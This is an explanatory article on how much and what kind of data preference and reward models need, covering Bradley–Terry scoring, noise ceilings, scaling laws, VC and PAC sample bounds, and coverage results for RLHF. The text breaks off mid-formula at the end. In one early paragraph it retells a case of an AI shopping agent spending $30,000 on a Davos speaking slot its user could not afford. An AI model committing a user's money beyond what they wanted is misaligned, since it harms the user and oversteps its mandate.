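# How much data, and how varied, a model needs to predict human preferences robustly

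## What is being predicted, and how data and success are counted

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person or group will choose or favour. Economists fit such models to choices between gambles, psychologists to choices in laboratory games, and online shops to purchases. AI developers use reward models, which learn from people's judgements between pairs of language model responses and give each response a score. All of these models need behavioural data, meaning records of what people chose, rated or compared, and in what situation. The records never include every situation in which someone will later use the model, so it matters how many records, people and kinds of situation the data must cover before the model's predictions hold in situations outside the data.

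A user who asks an AI assistant to book a flight will probably let it share a name and date of birth, but may object if it gives the booking tool a passport number for a domestic trip. An assistant that asked about every item would be of little use. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts the user's answers instead. In the study, 205 participants decided what an imagined assistant could share in scenarios about subjects such as health, finance and entertainment. The system combined a language model, which read the user's own earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, which draws on the decisions of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no earlier decisions from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of just one to four requests improved that by 10.8%.

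This result may understate how much data a model needs, because the training and test decisions came from one study, with one recruitment site and one team writing the scenarios. Outside the study, a single request can require more than one prediction. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who told an AI agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. He did want to speak at Davos, but the agent also needed to predict whether he wanted to at that price.

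### From comparisons to scores

The simplest behavioural record is a comparison: one person preferred one of two options. To turn many comparisons into predictions, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, under which every option has a hidden score and the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

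If a direct flight has a score of 2.1 and a cheaper flight with a stopover has 1.0, the formula converts the difference of 1.1 into a 75% chance that a traveller picks the direct flight. Equal scores would give 50%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an equivalent form in which each option has a positive strength, and its chance of being picked is its share of the total strength. Strengths of 3 and 1 give 3 / (3 + 1), again 75%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

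Adding ten to both flights' scores does not change the result, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score of 2.1 therefore does not show whether the traveller likes the flight at all, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a reward score as an absolute utility.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures everything that matters about an option, only differences between scores count, and pairs are independent of one another and of who judged them. Real judgements often violate these assumptions. The last one matters most for how much data is needed. If half of all travellers take the direct flight nine times in ten and the other half take it one time in ten, a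 model with one score per flight will predict that travellers take it 50% of the time. That is the correct average for the population, but it doesn't describe any individual traveller. Collecting another million comparisons without recording who made them would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

### Four counts of the data

"How much data" can mean the total number of choices, the number of people, the number of distinct situations, or the number of choices per person. A million choices might come from a million people who each answered one question about flights, or from a hundred people who each made ten thousand choices on many subjects. The first dataset would measure precisely how a population divides on one subject, while the second would provide a lot of information about a hundred people but little about anyone else.

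Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, assembled Psych-101 to train a general model of human behaviour. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. That is an average of about 178 choices per person and 376 people per experiment, so the record of each person is modest despite the large total. The figure of 160 also needs care, because one experiment can present hundreds of different stimuli. Whether these count as hundreds of situations or one depends on what the model will later have to predict.

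Most collections grow in all four respects at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) separates the amount of data from its coverage, which is how well the data represent the situations, options and people the model will be used on. Oh and Gobet trained models on one sixteenth, one eighth, one quarter, one half and all of Psych-101, and kept all 160 experiments in every subset. Any difference between the resulting models therefore reflects the amount of data rather than its coverage. The reverse experiment would hold the number of choices fixed and vary the number of experiments.

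### Four tests of rising difficulty

A model can also succeed in more than one sense. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes out-of-sample tests, which use new cases from the same source as the training data, from out-of-domain tests, which use cases from a different source. Machine-learning researchers usually say in-distribution and out-of-distribution. A finer division into four is more useful for preference models:

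- New people in known situations. Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%.
- New situations of a known kind. The same researchers took a task that their training data presented as a story about spaceships and tested the model on a version about magic carpets. They also tested it on a repeated gamble with three options, when the training data held similar gambles with two options and with more than three.
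- New kinds of situation. They left every study of logical reasoning out of the training data and then tested the model on one.
- Cases that someone selects because the model scores them highly. A developer has a language model write a thousand responses and keeps the one with the top score.

Whether a situation is merely new or of a new kind is partly a matter of judgement. A gamble with three options falls between cases the model was trained on, so it is an easier test than its novelty suggests. The type of novelty matters as well as the degree. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested reward models on paraphrased and translated responses and, separately, on mathematics and code. The type of model that did worse on the paraphrases and translations often did no worse than the other type on the new subjects.

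Personal assistants face an everyday version of the new-kind test. For example, someone who asks for quiet hotels because they sleep badly would presumably also like a ship's cabin far from the engine. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) describes tests of this sort, in which a language model is given one stated preference and must act on another that has the same reason behind it. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats such transfer as a requirement for any general assistant, since users should not have to restate their preferences for every new task.

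Selection by score is harder for a different reason. Every score contains some error, and the top-scoring response among a thousand is more likely than an average one to have an error in its favour. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary responses well and still be unreliable about the few that a developer ends up using. Liang reports that economists have met a related problem with a simple theory of how people play games, which predicted play in existing laboratory games very well but did poorly on new games that an algorithm had picked out as likely failures. Those games were chosen for expected failure rather than high scores, but in both cases good average accuracy on ordinary cases does not ensure accuracy on the selected ones.

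A robust preference model stays accurate in new kinds of situations and on cases selected using its own scores. Studies most often report accuracy for new people in known situations, which is a much weaker result.

### Accuracy, log-likelihood and the noise ceiling

Two measures of success are common in the literature. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the option the person preferred. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half. Negative log-likelihood also accounts for the model's confidence. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

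In the flight example, a model that gives the direct flight 75% has an error of 0.29 nats when the traveller takes it and 1.39 when the traveller does not. If travellers take it 75% of the time, the average error is 0.56. Guessing 50% every time would score 0.69. An overconfident model that gives the direct flight 99% has the same pairwise accuracy, 75%, but its average error is 1.16 nats, far worse than guessing. The right measure depends on the use. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because a developer who wants the best response can ignore the exact probabilities. An assistant that must decide whether to act or to ask first does need accurate probabilities.

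Differences in nats look tiny. An improvement from 0.55 to 0.50 means that the geometric average of the probabilities given to people's actual choices rose from about 58% to 61%. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare, because giving every option equal probability gives a score of 0.69 nats with two options and 1.39 with four.

No model given only the flights on offer could do better than 75% accuracy, or 0.56 nats, on these travellers. Oh and Gobet call this limit the noise ceiling and define it as the best achievable prediction performance after accounting for the irreducible randomness in people's responses. The ceiling depends on the model's inputs. If the 75% arose because three quarters of travellers always fly direct and a quarter never do, a model given each traveller's past bookings could approach 100%. Liang concludes that when a model is already near the best possible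 accuracy for its inputs, trying a new formula on the same inputs is futile, and progress requires measuring something else. She also describes completeness, the share of the gap between a naive guess and the ceiling that a model closes. If the error rate is 50% for a naive guess, 35% for the model and 25% at the ceiling, the model's completeness is 60%.

The ceiling on a model's accuracy is hard to estimate. One approach is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their first answers, and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That rate is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 68% to 80%, depending on how uncertainty is spread across the comparisons. If people pick their favourite with 80% probability every time, they agree with themselves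 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a model that always predicts the favourite is right 80% of the time. If some comparisons are certain and the rest are coin flips, the same agreement rate implies a ceiling of 68%. This range is rough because the 68% comes from only ten people.

When many people have answered the same question, researchers can predict each person's answers from the group average. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses this method to bound the ceiling, the highest score a model could be expected to reach. An average that includes the person's own answers gives an upper bound, and one that excludes them gives a lower bound. In brain research, where recordings are also noisy, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) examined four common methods in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. They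 found that the methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings, which can make a model seem to have no room for improvement when it does.

### How to read a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. The usual form for data is a power law, which Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write in terms of a floor that no amount of data removes and a reducible part above it:

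error = floor + *A* × *D*^(−α)

Here *D* is the number of records, *A* is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible part shrinks. Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/α) times the data, which is four times as much for an exponent of 0.5 and 2^10, or about 1,000 times, for an exponent of 0.1. At 0.1, a team with 10,000 comparisons would need about ten million, because each doubling of the data removes only about 7% of the reducible part. If the flight model stood at 0.60 nats against its floor of 0.56, a thousandfold increase in data at that exponent would bring it to 0.58.

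The formula describes the middle range of a curve. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), an early study of such curves, sketches steady improvement that ends in a region of irreducible error, to which mislabelled records contribute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving irreducible error out of a fit changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. That curve was for the size of language models, but the same arithmetic applies to data. Halving the reducible error takes 32 times as much data if the exponent is 0.2, and about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.1.

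The most important limit for robustness, according to Zhao and Ren, is that a new distribution can change both the slope and the floor of the curve. A curve measured on new people in known situations therefore can't be used to forecast performance in new kinds of situation. Their simplest model of learning suggests why. In it, common patterns turn up early, and later data mostly add rare ones. A pattern that occurs once in 100,000 records has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 10,000 and a 63% chance in the first 100,000, but a pattern that the collection process excludes will never appear.

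### Choices and preferences

All of these measures compare predictions with recorded choices, which are imperfect evidence of what people want. People sometimes choose by mistake. Wu and colleagues found that their participants often granted too much or too little access to their data, and a system that predicts such decisions perfectly will reproduce the errors. People also choose out of habit or take the least bad option. For example, a traveller may book the stopover every month because there is no direct flight.

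People sometimes have no settled preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often cannot say what they want until they have learned something about the options. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to the ratings that AI developers collect. People answer questions even when they have no opinion, and their answers shift with the wording and order of the questions. In the paper's experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating the questions catches some of these unreliable answers, but it does not catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind". Such a rater is consistent, so a model can predict the ratings very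 well without anyone noticing the misunderstanding.

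## How many choices are enough in theory

A finite number of choices reveals only part of a person's preference, even if that preference is settled and the person never makes a mistake. The number of choices a model needs to predict the rest depends mainly on how many different patterns of preference it has to allow for.

Suppose each traveller values an hour at some fixed amount, and takes the faster flight whenever the extra fare per hour saved is less than that. This theory can fit either answer to a single question, such as whether a traveller would pay $80 to save an hour. But if a researcher asks about two different prices, the theory rules out accepting the higher price and refusing the lower. A looser theory might let travellers rank flights in any order, provided the ranking is transitive. If a researcher asks about a thousand pairs of flights, and no flight appears in two pairs,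 some ranking will fit any set of answers, but the theory still can't predict the choice in a new pair.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of questions for which a theory can fit every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the theory about the value of an hour and infinite for the theory that allows any ranking. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, motivate the measure with a theorist who wants to persuade a sceptical journal editor. The theorist cannot change a subject's answers but can choose the questions, so the editor has reason to distrust a small experiment that the theory was bound to pass. If the experiment has more questions than the VC dimension, some combination of answers would contradict the theory, whichever questions the theorist picked.

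### From flexibility to a number of choices

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, relates a model's flexibility to the number of training choices it needs. "Approximately correct" means the model mispredicts at most a small share ε of new choices. "Probably" means this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky draw of training questions can make any model inaccurate.

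The number of questions needed for the traveller's hour can be worked out by hand. Suppose the model predicts that the traveller will accept any price up to the highest they have accepted so far, and nothing above it. It then errs only on prices between that one and the traveller's true limit. Its error rate can exceed 5% only if no training question fell among the 5% of prices just below the limit. With *n* random questions, the chance of this is 0.95^*n*, which drops below 5% at 59 questions.

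For a theory of VC dimension *d*, and choices without noise, Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, give a general bound that Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Leaving out constants, the number of choices that suffices is

(*d* × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

At an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, this comes to about 660 choices for a VC dimension of 10 and 60,000 for a VC dimension of 1,000. A tighter result by Hanneke in 2016 removes the factor ln(1/ε) and lowers the figures to about 260 and 20,000. In general, nobody can improve on Hanneke's bound by more than a constant factor, because for some preferences and some distributions of questions, every learning method needs that many choices. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of choices guarantees this accuracy.

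Noise makes the requirement much larger. If people never slip, a single contrary choice refutes a wrong theory, and a theory that is wrong on 5% of questions meets a contrary choice about once in every 20. If people do slip, a contrary choice may be a mistake, so the model has to compare how often rival theories agree with the data. Random variation in those rates shrinks only with the square root of the number of choices. An error bound in Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), *Recovering Utility*, leads to a requirement of the form

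(*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

again without constants. The result is about 5,200 choices for a VC dimension of 10 and 400,000 for 1,000. The error now means the shortfall against the best theory in the class. For the travellers who take the direct flight 75% of the time, an error of 0.05 would mean an accuracy of at least 70%.

These are choices by one person, or by people who all share one preference. Psych-101 holds about 178 choices per participant, well short of 5,200. A model of individuals trained on such data has to use information from other people, which the basic bounds do not cover. However, Basu and Echenique report a follow-up by Basu showing that a finite VC dimension is also enough to recover how preferences are distributed across a population.

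### Uncertainty and time

Basu and Echenique computed the VC dimension of the main economic theories of choice under uncertainty. In their setting, a person chooses between bets whose payoffs depend on which of several states of the world occurs, such as which of ten horses wins a race.

Under expected utility theory, the person gives each horse a probability and takes the bet with the higher expected payoff. The VC dimension equals the number of states, which is 10 for ten horses, so 11 questions are enough to make the theory falsifiable.

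Many people's choices violate expected utility. In the best-known violation, the Ellsberg paradox, people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Someone might rather bet on red from an urn that is half red and half black than from an urn of unknown mixture, and have the same preference when betting on black. No probabilities fit both choices, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. Economists have loosened expected utility to allow for this aversion to ambiguity, but the looser models need more data.

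Choquet expected utility assigns a weight to every set of horses, so ten horses have 1,024 weights, which need not add up as probabilities do. Basu and Echenique show that its VC dimension grows exponentially with the number of states, and is at least 252 for ten states and 184,756 for twenty. In max–min expected utility, a person has a collection of probability distributions and judges each bet by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility. The VC dimension of this model is 2 with two states but infinite with three or more, because the collection can take increasingly complicated shapes to fit more answers.

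For choices over time, by contrast, added structure makes a theory much easier to learn. Chase and Prasad consider a person who compares plans that pay different amounts in each of *T* periods. If later payments count for less but the discounts can take any values consistent with that, the VC dimension lies between *T* − 1 and *T* + 1. Economists usually assume a formula for the discounts instead. Exponential discounting multiplies the value of a payment by the same factor for each period of delay. Hyperbolic discounting assumes people are more impatient about a delay that starts soon than about one that starts later. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a one-off reduction to exponential discounting for any payment that isn't immediate. For all three formulas, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

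The proof works by counting the combinations of answers the theory allows. Under exponential discounting, the difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in the discount factor, and the person's answer can change only where the polynomial crosses zero. With 1,000 periods, each question has at most 999 crossings. Fourteen questions therefore divide the possible discount factors into at most 13,987 ranges, each with one set of answers. Since 14 answers can be combined in 16,384 ways, the theory can't fit every combination. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 13, compared with about 1,000 without the exponential formula.

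The table applies the two bounds to these theories at an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%. The figures are only orders of magnitude because the bounds omit constants.

| Theory | VC dimension | Choices without noise | Choices with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, 10 states | 10 | 660 | 5,200 |
| Choquet, 10 states | at least 252 | at least 15,000 | at least 100,000 |
| Choquet, 20 states | at least 184,756 | at least 11 million | at least 74 million |
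| Max–min, 3 or more states | infinite | no finite number | no finite number |
| Exponential discounting, 1,000 periods | 9 to 13 | 600 to 840 | 4,800 to 6,400 |
| Unrestricted discounting, 1,000 periods | 999 to 1,001 | 60,000 | 400,000 |

Basu and Echenique assumed that people care only about expected payoffs in money. Allowing for different attitudes to risk would raise all their dimensions.

A theory can allow for caution and still be learnable. The max–min theory has a finite VC dimension if its collection of distributions has a limited number of corners. *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion* (Nunez and Schneider, 2024) shows that the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, is also PAC learnable.

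### Learning from purchases

A purchase contains more information than a comparison, because the shopper has rejected every other affordable basket. Even so, a model can easily explain past purchases without being able to predict new ones. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2018) starts from Afriat's theorem, a classic result in economics. Roughly, if any utility function explains a finite set of purchases, then so does one in which more is always better and each extra unit adds no more than the last, so assuming that utility has this shape rules out almost nothing.

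Beigman and Vohra showed in 2006 that no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases if the shopper may have any utility function for which more is better. Their proof shows that the fat-shattering dimension of this class, a counterpart of the VC dimension for predictions that are quantities, is infinite. They also found that a finite number is enough for shoppers whose purchases cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of any change in income. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022) restate this result as a theorem in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*. For these shoppers, the number of observations that suffices grows only as a power of 1/ε and 1/δ, whatever the distribution of prices. The condition excludes, for example, a shopper who might switch everything in the basket after a one-cent raise.

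Zadimoghaddam and Roth get a number from a stronger assumption, that each unit of a good is worth a fixed amount to the shopper. Their algorithm keeps upper and lower limits on the relative value of every pair of goods, and each purchase can tighten them. For example, someone who buys more coffee than tea when coffee costs twice as much must value coffee at least twice as highly. For *n* goods, the method needs on the order of *n*² ln(*n*²/δ) / δ observations, where δ is both the error and the chance of failure. With ten goods and a δ of 0.05, that is about 15,000 observations.

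That figure depends more on the algorithm than on the problem. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) study the same kind of shopper and prove a tight bound proportional to the number of goods divided by the error. For ten goods this is about 200 observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A large theoretical requirement may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found a better method or proof.

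### Noisy answers and closed classes

Many reasonable classes of preference have an infinite VC dimension. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, show that an analyst can still eventually learn any preference in such a class, even though no single sample size is enough for all of them. They assume that a person faced with two options picks the preferred one more than half the time, but they assume nothing else about the pattern of mistakes. Their estimator chooses a preference in the class that contradicts the fewest recorded choices.

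The danger is overfitting, in which the estimator treats mistakes as preferences or fits the data perfectly with an absurd preference. For example, a researcher might ask a person to compare amounts of money between zero and one dollar, and the person prefers more to less. A rival preference treats zero as being as good as a dollar, ranks one cent lowest, and agrees that more is better from one cent up. If no question involves an amount below one cent, the rival fits every answer. If the researcher adds amounts down to a tenth of a cent, a new rival that ranks a tenth of a cent lowest fits those answers too. However much data the researcher adds in this way, some rival still fits, and every rival still treats zero as being as good as a dollar.

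Chambers and colleagues exclude such families with two conditions. Preferences must be locally strict, meaning that whenever one option is at least as good as another, some tiny change to the two makes the first strictly better. The class of preferences must also be closed, meaning that if a sequence of preferences in the class approaches a limit, the limit is also in the class. The rivals in the money example are all locally strict, but their limit is not, because it ties zero with every other amount and small changes to those amounts don't break the tie. The class of all locally strict preferences is therefore not closed, so an analyst has to work with a smaller class.

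In a closed class, the estimates cannot approach a limit of that kind, because any limit is itself a locally strict preference. If the limit differs from the true preference, the two disagree over a range of questions, and a sufficiently varied experiment keeps sampling from that range. People follow their true preference more often than not, so with enough data it matches more of their answers to those questions than the false one does, which rules the false one out. In many settings, an analyst can obtain a closed class by assuming that more of a good thing is better, together with a weak form of transitivity. In the money example, this assumption rules out every alternative preference before any data are collected.

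Chambers and colleagues' later paper, *Recovering Utility*, studies the strength of preferences, where the guarantees weaken quickly as the number of goods grows. Under the paper's smoothness condition, halving the bound on the error in a person's utility function takes 16 times as many choices with two goods and 1,024 times as many with five. The result also requires the chance of a correct choice to stay above some fixed level over one half, however similar the options are. The Bradley–Terry model does not meet this requirement because its probabilities approach 50% as two scores get closer, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to standard reward models.

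### What the bounds assume

The noise-free bound assumes that the person's preference belongs to the class. If it does not, more data only bring the model closer to the best approximation within the class. A model limited to expected utility would learn quickly from the people in the Ellsberg example but keep mispredicting their choices between known and unknown odds. The Choquet theory could fit those choices but might need far more data. Economists can sometimes check the assumption, as Gauthier and colleagues do when they use learnability bounds to test whether a shopper belongs to a narrow class. If every demand function that fits the data must lie close to the true one, and a fitted one lies far from the class, then the shopper very probably does not belong to it. The test still needs a broader class that contains the shopper.

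All the PAC bounds also assume that test questions come from the same distribution as training questions, so they bound only in-distribution accuracy. The 5% error limit applies to the average over all questions. If overnight flights made up 5% of the questions, a model could be wrong about every one of them and still satisfy the bound. If a traveller then moved to a job where half the trips were overnight, the model could be wrong half the time. Another 60,000 choices from the old distribution might not help much, because only one in twenty would concern an overnight flight. Other bounds depend explicitly on how well the training data cover the cases in use.

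A strong theory can make up for some gaps in the observed choices. Chambers and colleagues point out that, under expected utility with known odds, choices among a small range of lotteries determine the preference over all lotteries with the same prizes. An analyst could therefore ask only about moderate odds and still predict choices at extreme ones. These predictions depend on the theory being correct, so they would fail for people who treat a 1% chance differently than expected utility implies.

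### Why there is no number for a large neural network

These results do not give a useful sample size for a large neural network. A network that can memorise any set of answers to its training questions has, by definition, a VC dimension at least as large as its training set, so the bound exceeds the data available. If the dimension were a billion, the noisy formula would give 400 billion choices, about 37,000 times the size of Psych-101. A developer also cannot substitute the number of parameters for the VC dimension, because some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension, as Basu and Echenique note.

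Even if the bounds gave a figure of 400 billion choices, the network could succeed with fewer. The bounds have to hold for the least favourable preference and distribution of questions, and for any method of picking a theory that fits the data. Human preferences are presumably far more regular than that worst case, and a language model has already learned a good deal about people from text. The VC dimension also describes everything a network could fit, but training makes the network settle on some fits much more readily than others, and its accuracy depends on the fit it finds. Developers therefore have to measure how a network's error falls as data increases.

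The theory suggests qualitatively that prior knowledge reduces the need for data. With 1,000 periods, assuming a discounting formula cuts the data required roughly a hundredfold. But Chase and Prasad warn that if the person discounts by a formula the analyst does not know, the analyst is no better off than with unrestricted weights. Experiments on choices between gambles have measured how much building theory into a model helps in practice.

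Choosing each question based on the previous answers can reduce the number needed even further. Chase and Prasad show that an analyst who does this can find a single discount parameter with a number of questions that grows only with ln(1/ε), however many periods there are. The same approach works for the value of an hour. If prices range evenly from $0 to $200, a researcher can ask about $100 first and then halve the remaining range with each answer. Four questions narrow the traveller's limit to a range of $12.50. Guessing the midpoint of that range mispredicts the traveller's choice at about 3% of prices at most, whereas 59 random questions were needed to get the error down to 5%. This works only if the traveller answers reliably, because one mistaken answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

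## Why the choice of data can matter more than its amount

Suppose one booking in 10,000 is for a trip to a funeral, and these travellers care far more about arriving on time than about the fare. A million random bookings would include about 100 of these trips. If a model needs 10,000 examples of them, a developer could collect about 100 million random bookings, or seek out people travelling to funerals and record 10,000 of their choices.

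A hundred examples give limited information about people's preferences. If 75% of people flying to a funeral take the earlier of two flights, an estimate from 100 choices will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points from 10,000. A hundred trips must also cover short and long journeys, cheap and expensive fares, and people travelling alone or with children, so many combinations will have one example or none.

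As with the overnight flights under the PAC bounds, average accuracy will not reveal the problem, because mispredicting every funeral trip lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points.

Targeted collection only helps with situations somebody has thought of, and it is unnecessary if ordinary bookings already contain the relevant information. People flying to a job interview also need to arrive on time, and a model that represents both trips as having a fixed deadline can learn about one from the other. How much rare data a model needs therefore depends on how it represents the options.

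### Coverage under the Bradley–Terry model

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes this for a simple type of reward model. Each option has *d* numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. People's choices between pairs of options follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer estimates the weights from *n* comparisons and uses them to pick an option in each situation. The shortfall is the average difference in true score between the best option and the one picked.

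For a cautious method of picking options, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ *C* × coverage term × √((*d* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

The factor *C* grows exponentially with the range of possible scores but does not depend on the number of comparisons. If one option wins almost every time, each comparison gives little information about how far ahead that option is.

The coverage term is √(*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*), and a high value means poor coverage. Σ is a matrix of the average squares and cross-products of the differences in features between the two options in each comparison. *x* is the difference between the average features of the best options and those of a reference option. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

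In the simplest case, the best option differs from the reference by one unit of a single feature, and a share *q* of the comparisons vary only that feature, by one unit. The coverage term is then 1/√*q*. Suppose there are ten features and the developer wants a shortfall of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. If each feature varies in a tenth of the comparisons, the formula gives about 52,000 comparisons, leaving out *C*. If the important feature varies in only one comparison in 10,000, it gives 52 million. As with the funeral trips, the number of relevant comparisons determines what the model can learn.

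Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for any given level of coverage, there are cases where no method can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor, so a better algorithm would not remove it in general.

### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

Zhu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting scores to recorded choices, can fail however many comparisons there are. Their proof uses four options, which could be four flights:

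| Flight | True score |
|---|---|
| Daytime, with a meal | 0.1 |
| Daytime, no meal | 0 |
| Overnight, with a meal | −0.9 |
| Overnight, no meal | −1 |

Suppose a traveller rates overnight flights 1 point lower than daytime flights, and a meal adds 0.1. A dataset has a million comparisons, all but one between an overnight flight with a meal and one without. The last is between an overnight and a daytime flight, both without a meal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the traveller picks the overnight flight in that last comparison. If so, maximum likelihood gives overnight travel a positive weight, and the model recommends an overnight flight that is at least 1 point worse than the best option. Another million comparisons of the overnight flights would not correct this, because those flights differ only in the meal. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall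 stays above 0.1 however many comparisons are collected this way.

The same model would do very well on a held-out sample of the data, because nearly all the test comparisons would also be between the two overnight flights, which it would predict about as well as anyone could. Low error on cases like the training data therefore does not limit how much a developer can lose by acting on the model's scores.

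Zhu and colleagues' cautious method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, avoids this failure. It scores each way of picking options by its worst result under any set of weights reasonably consistent with the data. In effect, it subtracts a penalty from each option's score that grows with the score's uncertainty. With the daytime flight without a meal as the reference, the penalty for an overnight flight is large because its score depends on a single comparison, while the penalty for a meal is tiny because its value depends on 999,999. With enough data, the method picks the daytime flight with a meal, even though nobody compared that flight with anything.

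Pessimism improves the model's picks, but the model still has only one comparison from which to predict whether a traveller prefers to fly overnight. If overnight flights were better, the model would still avoid them, and the guarantee would only be that it does about as well as the best option the data cover.

The theorem also does not fully apply to the reward models that developers use. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that the true score is a weighted sum of them. When they allow more general score functions, their error bound includes a term that does not shrink as data grow, and they leave open whether it can be removed. Developers also cannot compute the pessimistic estimate directly for a large neural network. A common substitute is to penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour during training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT in 2022.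 Zhu and colleagues see their result as a reason to use this penalty, because it keeps the model near responses that the comparisons cover.

The discussion so far concerns offline learning, where the dataset is fixed. A developer who learns online can collect new comparisons to fill the gap in the data. Zhu and colleagues point out that the developer can use their error bound to choose the next pair to ask about, which is the one whose difference in features the existing data cover worst. In the example, that pair is an overnight flight and a daytime flight. Having 21 such comparisons instead of one lowers the chance that most of them favour the overnight flight from 27% to about 1%, which is a bigger improvement than a million comparisons about meals would bring.

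These reductions in data depend on shared features. If a meal were worth something different on daytime flights, we could learn nothing about the best option from the overnight comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse the extreme case in which each response's score is independent of the others. The comparisons then contain no information about responses they don't include, and the best estimate for such a response is the overall average.

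### Margins and connectivity

Zhu and colleagues study whether a developer can pick a good option. Predicting people's choices between all pairs of options is harder, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties of the data that determine how hard it is.

One factor is the margin, the difference between the true scores of two options. If a direct flight has a score of 2.1 and a flight with a stopover has 1.0, a model's estimate of the difference can be off by a whole point and the ranking will still be correct. If the scores are 2.1 and 2.0, an error of 0.2 can reverse the order.

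The other is connectivity, which measures whether the training comparisons can distinguish between score functions that would rank the test options differently. For any two score functions the model could learn, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much the functions disagree about the score difference in each training pair, then average the squares of these disagreements. They divide this average by the variance of the two functions' disagreement over the test options. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions. If it is near zero, two functions can agree on almost all the training data and still disagree widely on the test options.

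In the example of the four flights, two functions that differ only in the weight of overnight travel give different results for one training comparison in a million. If all four flights are equally common in the test, connectivity is 0.000004. It would be 2 if half the comparisons varied the meal and half varied the time of day. Zhu and colleagues' coverage term has an excellent value, close to 1, for the original million comparisons because the best flight differs from the reference only in its meal, whereas connectivity depends on the worst-covered difference between any of the options. The data are therefore good enough for a pessimistic model to pick a flight but far too narrow for predicting travellers' choices in general.

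When options have no features and the model must learn a separate score for each, connectivity depends on a graph with a line between every two options that somebody has compared. If the graph is in separate pieces, connectivity is zero. For example, if people only compare flights with flights and trains with trains, the data can't show whether anyone prefers a flight to a train.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two properties in a lower limit on accuracy, which holds for any threshold *k*:

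accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a margin of at least *k* − *D* × complexity / (*k*² × connectivity)

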